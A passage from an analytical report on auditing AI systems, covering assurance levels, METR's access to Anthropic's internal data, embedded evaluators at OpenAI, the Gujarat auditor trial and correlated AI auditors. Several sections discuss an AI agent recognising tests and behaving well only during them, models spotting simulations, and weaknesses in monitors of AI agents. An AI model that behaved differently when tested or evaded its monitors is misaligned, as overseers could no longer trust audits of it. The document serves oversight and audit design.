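The City of Vienna took a credit company's word that it had explained its decision, although a court had already found the explanation inadequate. An auditor who checks every claim independently avoids this mistake but spends more time and money, and needs access that the auditee may not want to give. The auditor therefore has to decide how much to take on trust, and the answer can differ for each rule.

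### From cooperative review to assumed deception

The insurer's auditor could work in any of four ways, listed here in order of increasing suspicion.

| Approach | Access | Time | What the auditor still trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative review | Documents and staff that the insurer selects | Days | The documents are genuine, complete and typical |
| Tests the auditor chooses | A working copy of the agent | Weeks | The copy matches the live agent and behaves the same way when tested |
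| Unannounced checks | A standing right to enter offices and read live systems | Spread over the quarter | The days checked resemble the others |
| Audit built to withstand deception | Every relevant system, plus records that outsiders hold | Continuous | The outside witnesses and the auditor's own tools |

When an insurer wants to find its own mistakes, a cooperative review can be the quickest way to find them, because the insurer will point the auditor directly to the awkward cases. A cooperative review works badly when the insurer would rather the auditor missed something.

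Unannounced checks catch habits better than rare events. Suppose busy staff let large payments go out on 20 of the quarter's 92 days and approve them afterwards. An auditor who watches the approvals on 10 days chosen at random has a 93% chance of being there on at least one of those days. If staff did this on only two days, the chance would fall to 21%. Rule A allows no exceptions, so the auditor would still have to match every payment to its approval.

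### Volkswagen and the predictable test

Laboratory emissions tests for cars follow a set routine. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen installed software in certain diesel cars that detected these tests and turned on full emissions controls only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard. Routine checks of cars already on the road did not reveal the problem. Manufacturers ran most of these checks themselves, and the agency tested only a few dozen vehicles a year.

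Researchers at West Virginia University, working with a non-governmental organisation, raised concerns after studying emissions on the road. According to *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, a statement by California's air regulator, CARB, Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had used the software, after the EPA and CARB demanded an explanation.

More laboratory tests would not have helped, and the same is true of Rule B if the agent can tell a test from a real claim. Suppose the agent violates the rule in a fraction *p* of its ordinary refusals, but recognises a fraction *d* of the auditor's tests and behaves perfectly in those. The auditor then sees violations at a rate of *p* × (1 − *d*). After 3,000 clean pairs, the auditor can be 95% confident that this rate is below 0.1%, which means only that

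*p* < 0.001 / (1 − *d*)

If the agent recognises nine tests in ten, its true violation rate could be as high as 1%, ten times the tolerance. If it recognises every test, a clean result puts no upper limit on that rate. This can happen without anyone at the insurer planning it. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute left GPT-6 Astra out of some of their replays because it recognised simulations too often.

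The auditor can compare the test with ordinary use, as the West Virginia researchers did. One way is to take 1,000 files that the live system refused and run them, unchanged, through the test copy. If chance alters 1 answer in 500, about two of the refusals should turn into payments. If 40 do, the copy is not behaving like the live agent, and the 3,000 pairs cannot support the claim about Rule B, whatever the reason for the difference.

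### What inputs and outputs leave out

An auditor who can only send inputs to a system and read its outputs has black-box access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguish this from two deeper kinds of access. With white-box access, the auditor can examine the model's internal numbers and retrain it. With outside-the-box access, the auditor can see surrounding information such as training data, source code, documentation, how the company uses the system and the results of the company's own tests.

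They argue against relying on black-box access, first because there are so many possible inputs that auditors have to guess which ones matter. Auditors can easily miss failures that appear only with unusual inputs. An auditor also can't study the parts of a system separately. If the insurer's agent never mentions a disability, the model may be ignoring it, or a filter may be deleting the words before anyone sees them. And a developer that knows the test cases can correct the answers to those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

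With white-box access, an auditor can search for failures more efficiently, study the mechanism behind a bad output, and retrain the model to see whether it has dangerous abilities it doesn't normally display. Some of this is possible without handing over the model. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement where auditors can run any procedure on the model but can't copy it.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Outputs are concrete evidence about the system itself, the method works for any type of model, and it carries fewer risks for the company than deeper access. But the paper goes too far in treating the results as guaranteed to match the system's behavior in practice. They match only if the auditor queries the system in use and that system behaves the same way when tested as it does otherwise. Volkswagen's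 diesel cars, for example, emitted less during emissions tests than on the road.

The insurer rents its model, so it probably couldn't offer white-box access. It can provide the agent's instructions, the filters around the model, a history of changes and the live refusals. For Rule B, an auditor with limited bargaining power should insist on these first, because an instruction never to mention disabilities would be easy to see in the files but hard to infer from the refusals.

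### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits of frontier AI companies by how much the auditor still has to assume, and call the grades AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

At AAL-1, limited assurance, the auditor spends a few weeks on one system. It can query several versions, switch safety filters off and read the chain of thought, but it mostly accepts the company's statements about training and management without checking them. After three weeks, it might report that it found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. It could miss an ability that takes skill to bring out, a written policy that nobody follows, or a second system that the company never mentioned.

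An AAL-2 audit, which provides moderate assurance, takes months and extends to the company's practices. The auditor repeats some of the company's evaluations, reads the records of its decisions, interviews staff in several departments and confirms that the model it tested is the one in use. These checks can detect sloppiness and cherry-picked results. The auditor still assumes that the areas it sampled are typical of the rest and that the company is not actively deceiving it, so a long-running effort at concealment could succeed.

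At AAL-3 (high assurance), the engagement lasts years and the auditor may examine anything. The auditor has white-box access to every model, monitors the company's systems continuously, and tracks how the company uses its computing power, so a large undisclosed training run would show up as unexplained computing. The auditor trusts that the monitoring works and that at least one of the several auditors involved is honest and competent. Its conclusions are very likely to be true, and it would uncover most concealment.

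AAL-4, very high assurance, is for an auditee with ample resources and a strong motive to cheat. Several teams that share no tools or staff verify each other's findings, inspectors arrive unannounced, and specialists check the hardware for tampering. Brundage and colleagues intend it for uses such as verifying an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China. The auditor still trusts the hardware supply chain and the cryptography.

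When they published the scheme in January 2026, AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had achieved. They recommended it as the minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, which they thought possible by mid-2026. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were out of reach because the necessary tools and institutions did not exist. Accounting for a company's computing power is technically difficult. Developers had tested secure environments that protect both the model and the auditor's tests, but only on small systems not in commercial use. There was no agreement on how large a change to a system should invalidate an earlier finding. They thought that with heavy investment, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year.

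The difficulty comes largely from trying to vouch for a whole company, and a narrower claim is easier to protect. For Rule A, the auditor needs to know only that the bank's list covers every payment and that nobody has altered the approval log, not everything the insurer does with its computers.

### What an inside reviewer can contest

Evaluators have gained much more access since Casper and colleagues wrote. In early 2024, outside auditors of private models mostly had black-box access and a short description of the model. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from agents that the companies use internally.

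From August to October, METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's summary of what it received, which includes test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Almost all of this is outside-the-box access. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR neither requested nor received a chance to try the unreleased models, so it could study Anthropic's measurements but not repeat them.

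The size of the speedup mattered because Anthropic had set itself a threshold. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes it as the point at which AI makes two years of progress possible in one, by which time the company plans to have taken specific steps to secure its models and monitor its own development work. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. METR could also read the private version, which, as Brinsa recounts, gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

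In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

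METR objected to the wording of the published sentence but did not prove it false. Its own estimate for October was about 2, and it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. A reader of the public report would have thought the company was safely below the threshold, while the company privately thought it might be above. METR could make this objection only because it had seen the private version.

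An inside reviewer can also check the reasoning. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous risk report had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one, and that the survey was weak evidence anyway. METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

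But this review, though unusually deep, was still cooperative. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR worked from the records and interviews it was given. If a bad result had been missing from the private version too, METR might not have noticed. The engagement resembles AAL-2 in its length and interviews, but it dealt with one question and included no tests of the newest models.

The public is in an even weaker position. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could reveal that these redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, but readers have to trust its judgement about evidence they cannot see.

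### A rule for when to be suspicious

An adversarial audit is worth its extra cost, *C*, when

*q* × *s* × *H* > *C*

Here *q* is the probability that the auditee or its system is concealing a violation, *s* is how much the adversarial methods raise the chance of finding it, and *H* is the harm that finding it would prevent. Suppose the methods cost an extra €200,000 and raise the chance of detection by 50 percentage points. They are then worth using if *q* exceeds 4% when the harm is €10 million, or 80% when the harm is €500,000.

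Nobody can measure *q* precisely, but an auditor can look for circumstances that raise one of the three factors. Any of the following is a good reason to audit a claim adversarially:

- **The auditee would gain a lot by hiding a violation.** Concealment is more likely when an honest answer would stop sales or trigger expensive duties.
- **The harm is grave or irreversible.** If the auditor is wrong, a later correction will not repair the damage.
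- **The key records come from the auditee.** An ordinary audit has little chance of noticing what such records omit, so independent evidence adds more.
- **Earlier statements proved false.** This applies to innocent mistakes too. The judge in the Autopilot case did not find that Tesla had deliberately hidden the crash data, but after its wrong assurance nobody could sensibly rely on another search by the company.

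An auditor should direct suspicion at the claim or record that raised it, and can cooperate on everything else. Almost every auditee supplies some of its own records, so a rule that made the whole audit adversarial because of one such record would be far too broad.

#### Rule A

The bank supplies the list of payments, and the insurer has little to gain from unapproved payments, which may cost it money. Most mistaken payments can be recovered. The approval log is the weak point because the insurer's finance department runs it. In a first audit, the auditor can work with the staff to match approvals to payments, as long as an outsider holds the log's hashes.

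The nine unapproved payments are a reason to make the next quarter's audit adversarial. If the insurer had assured its supervisor that a person approved every large payment, the assurance was false, even if the managers believed it. The auditor should copy the approval log on random days, without notice, and compare the copies with the final log it receives at the end of the quarter. If the final log contains an approval dated July 10 that is missing from a copy made on July 12, somebody added it later.

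#### Rule B

Here there are grounds for an adversarial audit from the start. The insurer saves money on every refusal. A claimant who goes months without a working wheelchair may suffer harm that a late payment can't undo. Claimants can seldom tell why the agent refused, and the insurer supplies the test copy and the list of refusals.

The auditor should therefore draw the refusals directly from the live system, keep the pairs secret until it runs them, and use the 1,000 unchanged files to check that the copy behaves like the live agent. Claims staff can still help by explaining which invoices tend to reveal a disability, as long as they don't see the final pairs. These precautions don't imply that the insurer is lying, because an agent can behave differently in a test without its operator knowing.

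### Cost, leaks and lost candour

Adversarial audits are expensive. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that, for a company that trains frontier models, an AAL-1 audit costs about $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. Sending a hash to an outside witness every day costs the insurer very little, and the 1,000 unchanged files need only computer time. A few targeted checks are therefore affordable even where cost is a good reason not to audit everything at the highest level.

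Companies also fear that an auditor with deep access could leak a trade secret or carry ideas from one client to another. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors read the most sensitive material on the company's premises or on monitored devices, under confidentiality agreements with real penalties. They also borrow the "clean team" from mergers, a separate group that sees the secrets but takes no part in decisions where knowing them could create a conflict of interest. The auditor's tests need protection too, because a company that can watch them will learn what to expect next time.

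Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in METR's assessment on similar grounds. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This is a reasonable argument for keeping evidence from competitors, but not from an auditor or regulator who is bound to secrecy. When a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditing standards already allow.

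Defensive record-keeping is harder to prevent. Employees who expect a hostile reader may write less, copy in a lawyer or settle difficult questions by phone. The records that establish whether Rule A was followed are fairly safe from this, because software writes them and the auditable claim fixes their fields in advance. But if claims staff stop recording their doubts about the agent in free-text notes, the auditor loses some of the best leads for Rule B.

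The strongest argument for less adversarial audits comes from aviation. NASA runs a confidential scheme through which American pilots can report their own mistakes, and the aviation regulator generally does not punish an unintentional violation that a pilot reports promptly. The scheme collects reports of near misses that no inspector would have seen. An auditor who uses every admission against the people being audited will hear few admissions.

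But airliners also carry flight recorders, which record whether or not the crew is candid. The insurer's supervisor could copy both the confidential reporting and the independent recording. Claims staff would report the agent's odd decisions to a confidential channel, with protection for honest mistakes but not for concealment. The auditor would run its own tests and take the rest of its proof from the bank's list and the witnessed approval log, none of which depends on anyone confessing.

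## Who should audit and who should pay

An auditor may be reluctant to find a violation if the insurer pays the fee and decides whom to hire next quarter, even if the auditor has the bank's list of payments and the right to arrive unannounced. An insurer with nine unapproved payments to explain could look for an auditor who accepts a manager's phone call as approval, and auditors would then compete on leniency as well as price. The Indian state of Gujarat had this kind of market for pollution audits, and a randomised trial there tested a way to fix it.

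### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the state regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certification for filing inaccurate reports.

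*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared the auditors' readings with measurements that independent engineers took at the same plants. Under the existing system, 29% of audits reported a reading below the legal limit when the true one was above it. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they were presumably less likely to attract attention than very low ones. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000, so some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements.

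The researchers and the regulator then put about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, under a new system with four parts:

- **Assignment:** the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random.
- **Payment:** a central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- **Back-checks:** engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without notice, usually within a couple of weeks.
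- **Accuracy pay:** in the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the trial did not simply attract more honest auditors. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. They also had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

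Every plant in the new system got all the reforms together, so the trial cannot show how much of the effect came from random assignment and how much from better pay or back-checks. Duflo and colleagues argue that the reforms depend on each other. Back-checks alone would do little while plants still chose their auditors, because auditors with a reputation for leniency would keep getting work. A higher fee alone would not stop a plant from paying the auditor extra on the side.

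### What carries over to AI

The insurer's auditor faces the same temptation as the auditors in Gujarat, and certification and rotation did not remove it there. Back-checks would also work well for Rule B. Suppose the auditor hides ten changed outcomes among the 3,000 pairs of claims. A second team that reruns a random fifth of the pairs has an 89% chance of including at least one of the ten (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If the agent's answers vary by chance, the team would have to run the suspicious pairs several times.

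Other audit findings can't be checked by repeating a measurement. If an auditor concludes that a developer's safeguards are adequate, a second auditor may disagree without showing that the first was dishonest or careless. Paying auditors for accuracy would then reward them for agreeing with whoever rechecks their work.

Random assignment also needs a large pool of auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, far more than there are organisations with experience inside a frontier AI company. An AI company will also object to opening its systems to an auditor it did not choose, since that auditor could learn much more than one who measures a plant's emissions. A state could let companies reject an assigned auditor on stated security grounds and then randomly assign another, which would still prevent them from choosing a lenient one.

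Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors. The reduction in pollution is probably the hardest result to reproduce, because it depended on a regulator that received the readings and often punished plants based on them. The Illinois attorney general, by comparison, will receive a redacted report.

### What the American rules leave to the auditee

The Illinois General Assembly banned financial interests between a developer and its auditor and barred the developer from making the fee, or its size, depend on the audit's results. But the developer still selects and pays the auditor every year. Since the Act expressly permits payment, the auditor's hope of being rehired probably doesn't count as a financial interest.

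California's AB 1405 has a wider test. According to the summary on Mondaq, auditors may not take a job if any financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They may not evaluate their own earlier work, so a firm that designed the insurer's approval system could not audit it. There is also a 12-month cooling-off period, so someone who ran the insurer's claims agent until March could not join an audit of it before the following March. On a strict reading, the hope of repeat business might count as a disqualifying interest, but that would stop almost any client from hiring the same auditor twice, which legislators are very unlikely to have intended.

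According to CalMatters, the panel that advised Governor Newsom in November 2026 wants the state to license auditors, revoke the licences of those who lose their independence or expertise, and consider assigning auditors to companies.

| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Check on the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | Developer | Developer | None |
| California AB 1405 | Auditee | Auditee | Removal from the register |
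| California panel's proposal | Possibly the state | AI companies | Loss of licence |
| Gujarat trial | Researchers, at random | Central pool | A fifth of readings repeated |

The panel also proposes a surcharge on audit fees, but the money would go to a public computing project rather than into a pool for auditors. A company that could negotiate the fee could reward a lenient auditor with a larger contract. It would matter much less that the company paid if the state assigned the auditor and fixed the fee.

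Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the AI laboratories so that the laboratories keep working with them. This pressure can exist even when the laboratories pay no fee. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can probably afford to lose an engagement. But it needs the developer's permission to study an unreleased model, and an evaluator without access to such models has little to evaluate. Central payment would not solve this problem unless the auditor also had a legal right of access.

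### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently let evaluators work on their premises, though no law required them to. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman followed. The companies then negotiated over what the evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing people familiar with the talks, reports that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

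#### METR at Anthropic

On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that six METR researchers have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. It adds that employees may talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

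Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Only METR has these terms. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish.

#### Four assessors at OpenAI

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it closer to a consultant than an auditor.

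Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four months of work by a team of six on whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safety controls. OpenAI selects the employees the team may interview, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a planned six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce is taking no payment and says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

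| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees | Internal tools like those of the company's risk assessors | Selected models, training checkpoints, data and monitoring records | A handful of models with raw chains of thought; selected safety tests and documents |
| Company may withhold | Customer data, privileged material, architecture details | Information, on technical, security or intellectual property grounds | Anything outside the agreed list |
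| Company may redact | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Further limit on publication | None announced | Employees' statements need confirmation | Nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |

Apollo's terms, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, include a rule on employees' statements that could matter a great deal. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a weekend, Apollo can publish this only after OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

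#### The case for embedding

Evaluators who work inside a company can find faults that nobody could find from outside. METR has published reports on two three-week tests of the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and both tests found new weaknesses. Such tests need access to the monitoring system, and its operator may not know what information to volunteer.

An auditor's right to describe the limits of its access is also valuable. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the findings unredacted. Readers can then treat a claim as unresolved when the company withheld the evidence needed to settle it, instead of assuming that the audit found no problem.

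#### The case against

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), a blog post from September, before Anthropic had published its terms, argues that METR is not a meaningful check. It says METR has too few staff, and any authority METR has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. The post also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have to withdraw from the audit.

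Anthropic compares its arrangement with the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic, because big banks get whole teams with rotating staff. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. A more basic difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

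Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replies in the same report that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more people. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor and has the final say on much of what they investigate.

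Embedding evaluators in the company largely resolves the old complaint that auditors saw too little, at least at Anthropic, whose published terms are clearly better than OpenAI's. It does not remove the conflict of interest. Personal ties matter most when an evaluator judges whether a risk is acceptable, and less when another team could repeat the work. The companies could therefore strengthen these arrangements by letting a second evaluator, whom they did not choose, repeat a random sample of the tests.

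### When one AI system audits another

Six people cannot read everything a frontier company produces, so they will hand much of the reading to AI. METR's investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for this after the Hugging Face attack, and one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that its output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. An AI auditor that runs on the same model as the system it audits may also share its blind spots, even if the people in charge are independent.

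Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore grade control of the auditor separately from the components that the auditor and the auditee share.

| Grade | Control of the auditor | Shared components |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | Same model version, prompts, safety filters, tools and hosting |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Different model version, but shared tools, filters or hosting |
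| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee hires and pays | Different model family, vendor and tools; at most a shared cloud |
| 3 | Someone other than the auditee appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI model; separate route to the data |

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its grades for who appoints and pays the auditor, for shared components, and for evidence. Even if a regulator appoints and pays the auditor, the audit gets a grade of 0 if the auditor uses the insurer's own model. If either side won't disclose what its system runs on, the grade for shared components is at most 1.

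The mathematics shows why sharing matters. Suppose the agent misses a fault with probability *p*ᴬ and the AI auditor misses it with probability *p*ᴮ, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses. The probability that both miss it is

*p*ᴬ*p*ᴮ + *ρ* × √[*p*ᴬ(1 − *p*ᴬ) × *p*ᴮ(1 − *p*ᴮ)]

If an agent and its auditor each miss 20% of faults, and their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of faults. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%. Out of 1,000 faults, the agent misses 200, of which an independent auditor would catch 160 and the correlated auditor 80. At a correlation of 1, the auditor would catch none of them.

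Adding more auditors of the same kind helps surprisingly little. The number of independent opinions that *n* equally correlated auditors provide is

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

If the correlation between auditors is 0.5, even a thousand of them provide fewer than two independent votes. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Buying from several vendors therefore does not guarantee independence. However, those judges scored text, and the correlation in an audit could be different.

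The paper estimates that an internal team using a second agent from the same model family would find and report only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. This figure is calculated from assumptions, not measured in a real audit. The paper assumes that 90% of a same-family auditor's misses share a cause with the agent's, and that an internal team reports 60% of the faults it catches. Other plausible values give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The paper's suggestion that a different model can be worth more than an outside auditor rests on similar assumptions, whereas the trial in Gujarat measured what happened when someone other than the audited party chose and paid the auditor. A regulator would do well to require both kinds of independence but should not quote the 5.9% as a finding.

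For Rule A, the insurer's auditor can avoid the problem cheaply by using an ordinary program, rather than an AI model, to match payments to approvals. The program should get its data directly from the bank, because if it uses the agent's own connection and that connection drops some payments, both the program and the agent will miss them.

Rule B is harder, since someone has to recognise every detail that reveals a disability. If the agent's model doesn't connect an invoice with wheelchairs, another copy of the model will probably overlook it too when building the pairs, and the auditor may test with a faulty pair. A person should check a sample of the pairs. Ghanem and Al-Bander also require a named person, never an AI system, to issue the audit's opinion.

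### The shortage of qualified auditors

Few organisations can do every part of an AI audit. In The Korea Times, James and Chase Malackowski, who run an AI assurance company and so have an interest in the matter, ask who will carry out the Illinois audits. Large accounting firms know how to examine an organisation against a written standard and sign a conclusion, but they have not yet built expertise in frontier models into their methods. Specialist AI evaluators have that expertise, but they test models and do not usually certify compliance.

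Many evaluators also have research relationships with the companies they would audit. The Illinois Act bans financial interests, and an unpaid research project is not obviously one, so the Malackowskis' claim that Illinois forbids these relationships seems too strong. The ties are still a concern, but stricter rules would shrink an already small pool of evaluators. METR, for example, is working at both Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Reuters, one measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

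The Malackowskis expect a profession to form, as it did around electrical safety after an insurance investigator opened a laboratory in 1894 that became Underwriters Laboratories. That could take longer than the year or so before the Illinois duty begins. Mixed teams would be quicker. An accounting firm could sign the report and check the company's controls, while AI specialists run the tests. Anthropic took a step in this direction by choosing Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as an embedded evaluator.

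The shortage is less serious for companies that only use AI. Any competent accounting firm could match the insurer's 5,000 payments, and a statistician who understands language models could design the pairs. An insurance supervisor could keep a list of such teams and assign one at random each year. It could pay that team a fixed fee from a levy on insurers and have another team repeat a fifth of the tests.

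## Who must prove compliance

Some questions will stay open even if the insurer neither chose nor paid the auditor. Three of the quarter's 5,000 large payments have no surviving approval record, and for some refusals nobody can build a fair test of Rule B. Legislators have to decide which side loses on these points. They also have to decide whether the question of compliance comes up before the agent settles its first claim or after somebody complains.

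### Before use or after harm

A law can forbid a system until its developer or operator has shown that it complies, as with new medicines and airliners. Or it can allow anyone to use the system and leave an authority or a victim to prove a breach later, as has always been the case with most software.

Who bears the burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence. Suppose the insurer's supervisor has read a few documents and thinks there is a 70% chance that the agent follows Rule B. If the insurer must first show that compliance is at least 90% likely, the agent stays switched off. If the supervisor must prove a breach on the balance of probabilities, the agent keeps running, because the 30% chance of a breach is well below 50%.

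Campaigners and at least one developer want developers to bear the burden of proof. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) quotes the advocacy group TechEquity, which wants developers, vendors and deployers to show that their tools do no harm. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of frontier models by qualified third parties. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), he wants the authorities to block or reverse the release of a model that fails, as they can with aircraft.

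### How sure a regulator should be

Let *p* be the probability that a system complies, *L* the loss from passing a bad system, and *B* the loss from blocking a good one. Approval does harm only if the system is bad, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *L*. Refusal does harm only if the system is good, so its expected loss is *p* × *B*. The regulator should approve when

(1 − *p*) × *L* < *p* × *B*

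which rearranges to

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *B*)

| Loss from passing a bad system, compared with blocking a good one | Approve if the probability of compliance exceeds |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 3 times as large | 75% |
| 10 times as large | 91% |
| 100 times as large | 99% |

The arithmetic is the same as for Blackstone's ten guilty people. If *L* is ten times *B*, the expected loss is 3*B* from approving the insurer's agent at 70% and 0.7*B* from refusing it, so the supervisor should refuse until it has better evidence.

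*L* depends partly on how quickly someone would notice a mistake. If an agent that discriminates would run for a year before anyone caught it, and close monitoring would cut that to a month, *L* falls to a twelfth. The threshold then drops from 91% to about 45%, so a 70% chance of compliance is enough. Monitoring helps with late payments, which the insurer can compensate for afterwards, but does little to reduce the harm from a fatal crash.

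A company that decides for itself will tend to set a lower threshold, because other people bear most of *L*. If the insurer expects to pay only a tenth of the loss, its threshold is 50%, compared with 91% when everyone's losses are counted. Lawsuits and fines shift some of the loss back to the company, but only if someone can prove the breach. A light burden of proof before use therefore works poorly when victims face a heavy one afterwards.

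Nobody can measure *L* and *B* exactly, and they fall on different people. The formula still helps identify what a dispute is about. If two people agree on the evidence about an agent but disagree about approving it, they must be weighing the losses differently.

### The UN rules for driverless vehicles

The rules for road vehicles are the fullest working example of putting the burden of proof on the developer. On June 24, 2026, a UN forum adopted two matching sets of rules for automated driving systems, which do all the driving within set conditions. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) explain in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* that there are two sets because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation 185 is for places such as the EU and Japan, where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale and one country's approval counts in the others.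 Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) is for the United States, Canada and China, which each decide whether to write it into national law.

#### What the manufacturer has to show

The manufacturer must demonstrate that its system poses no unreasonable risk, and it does so mainly through a safety case. One branch of such a case might run as follows:

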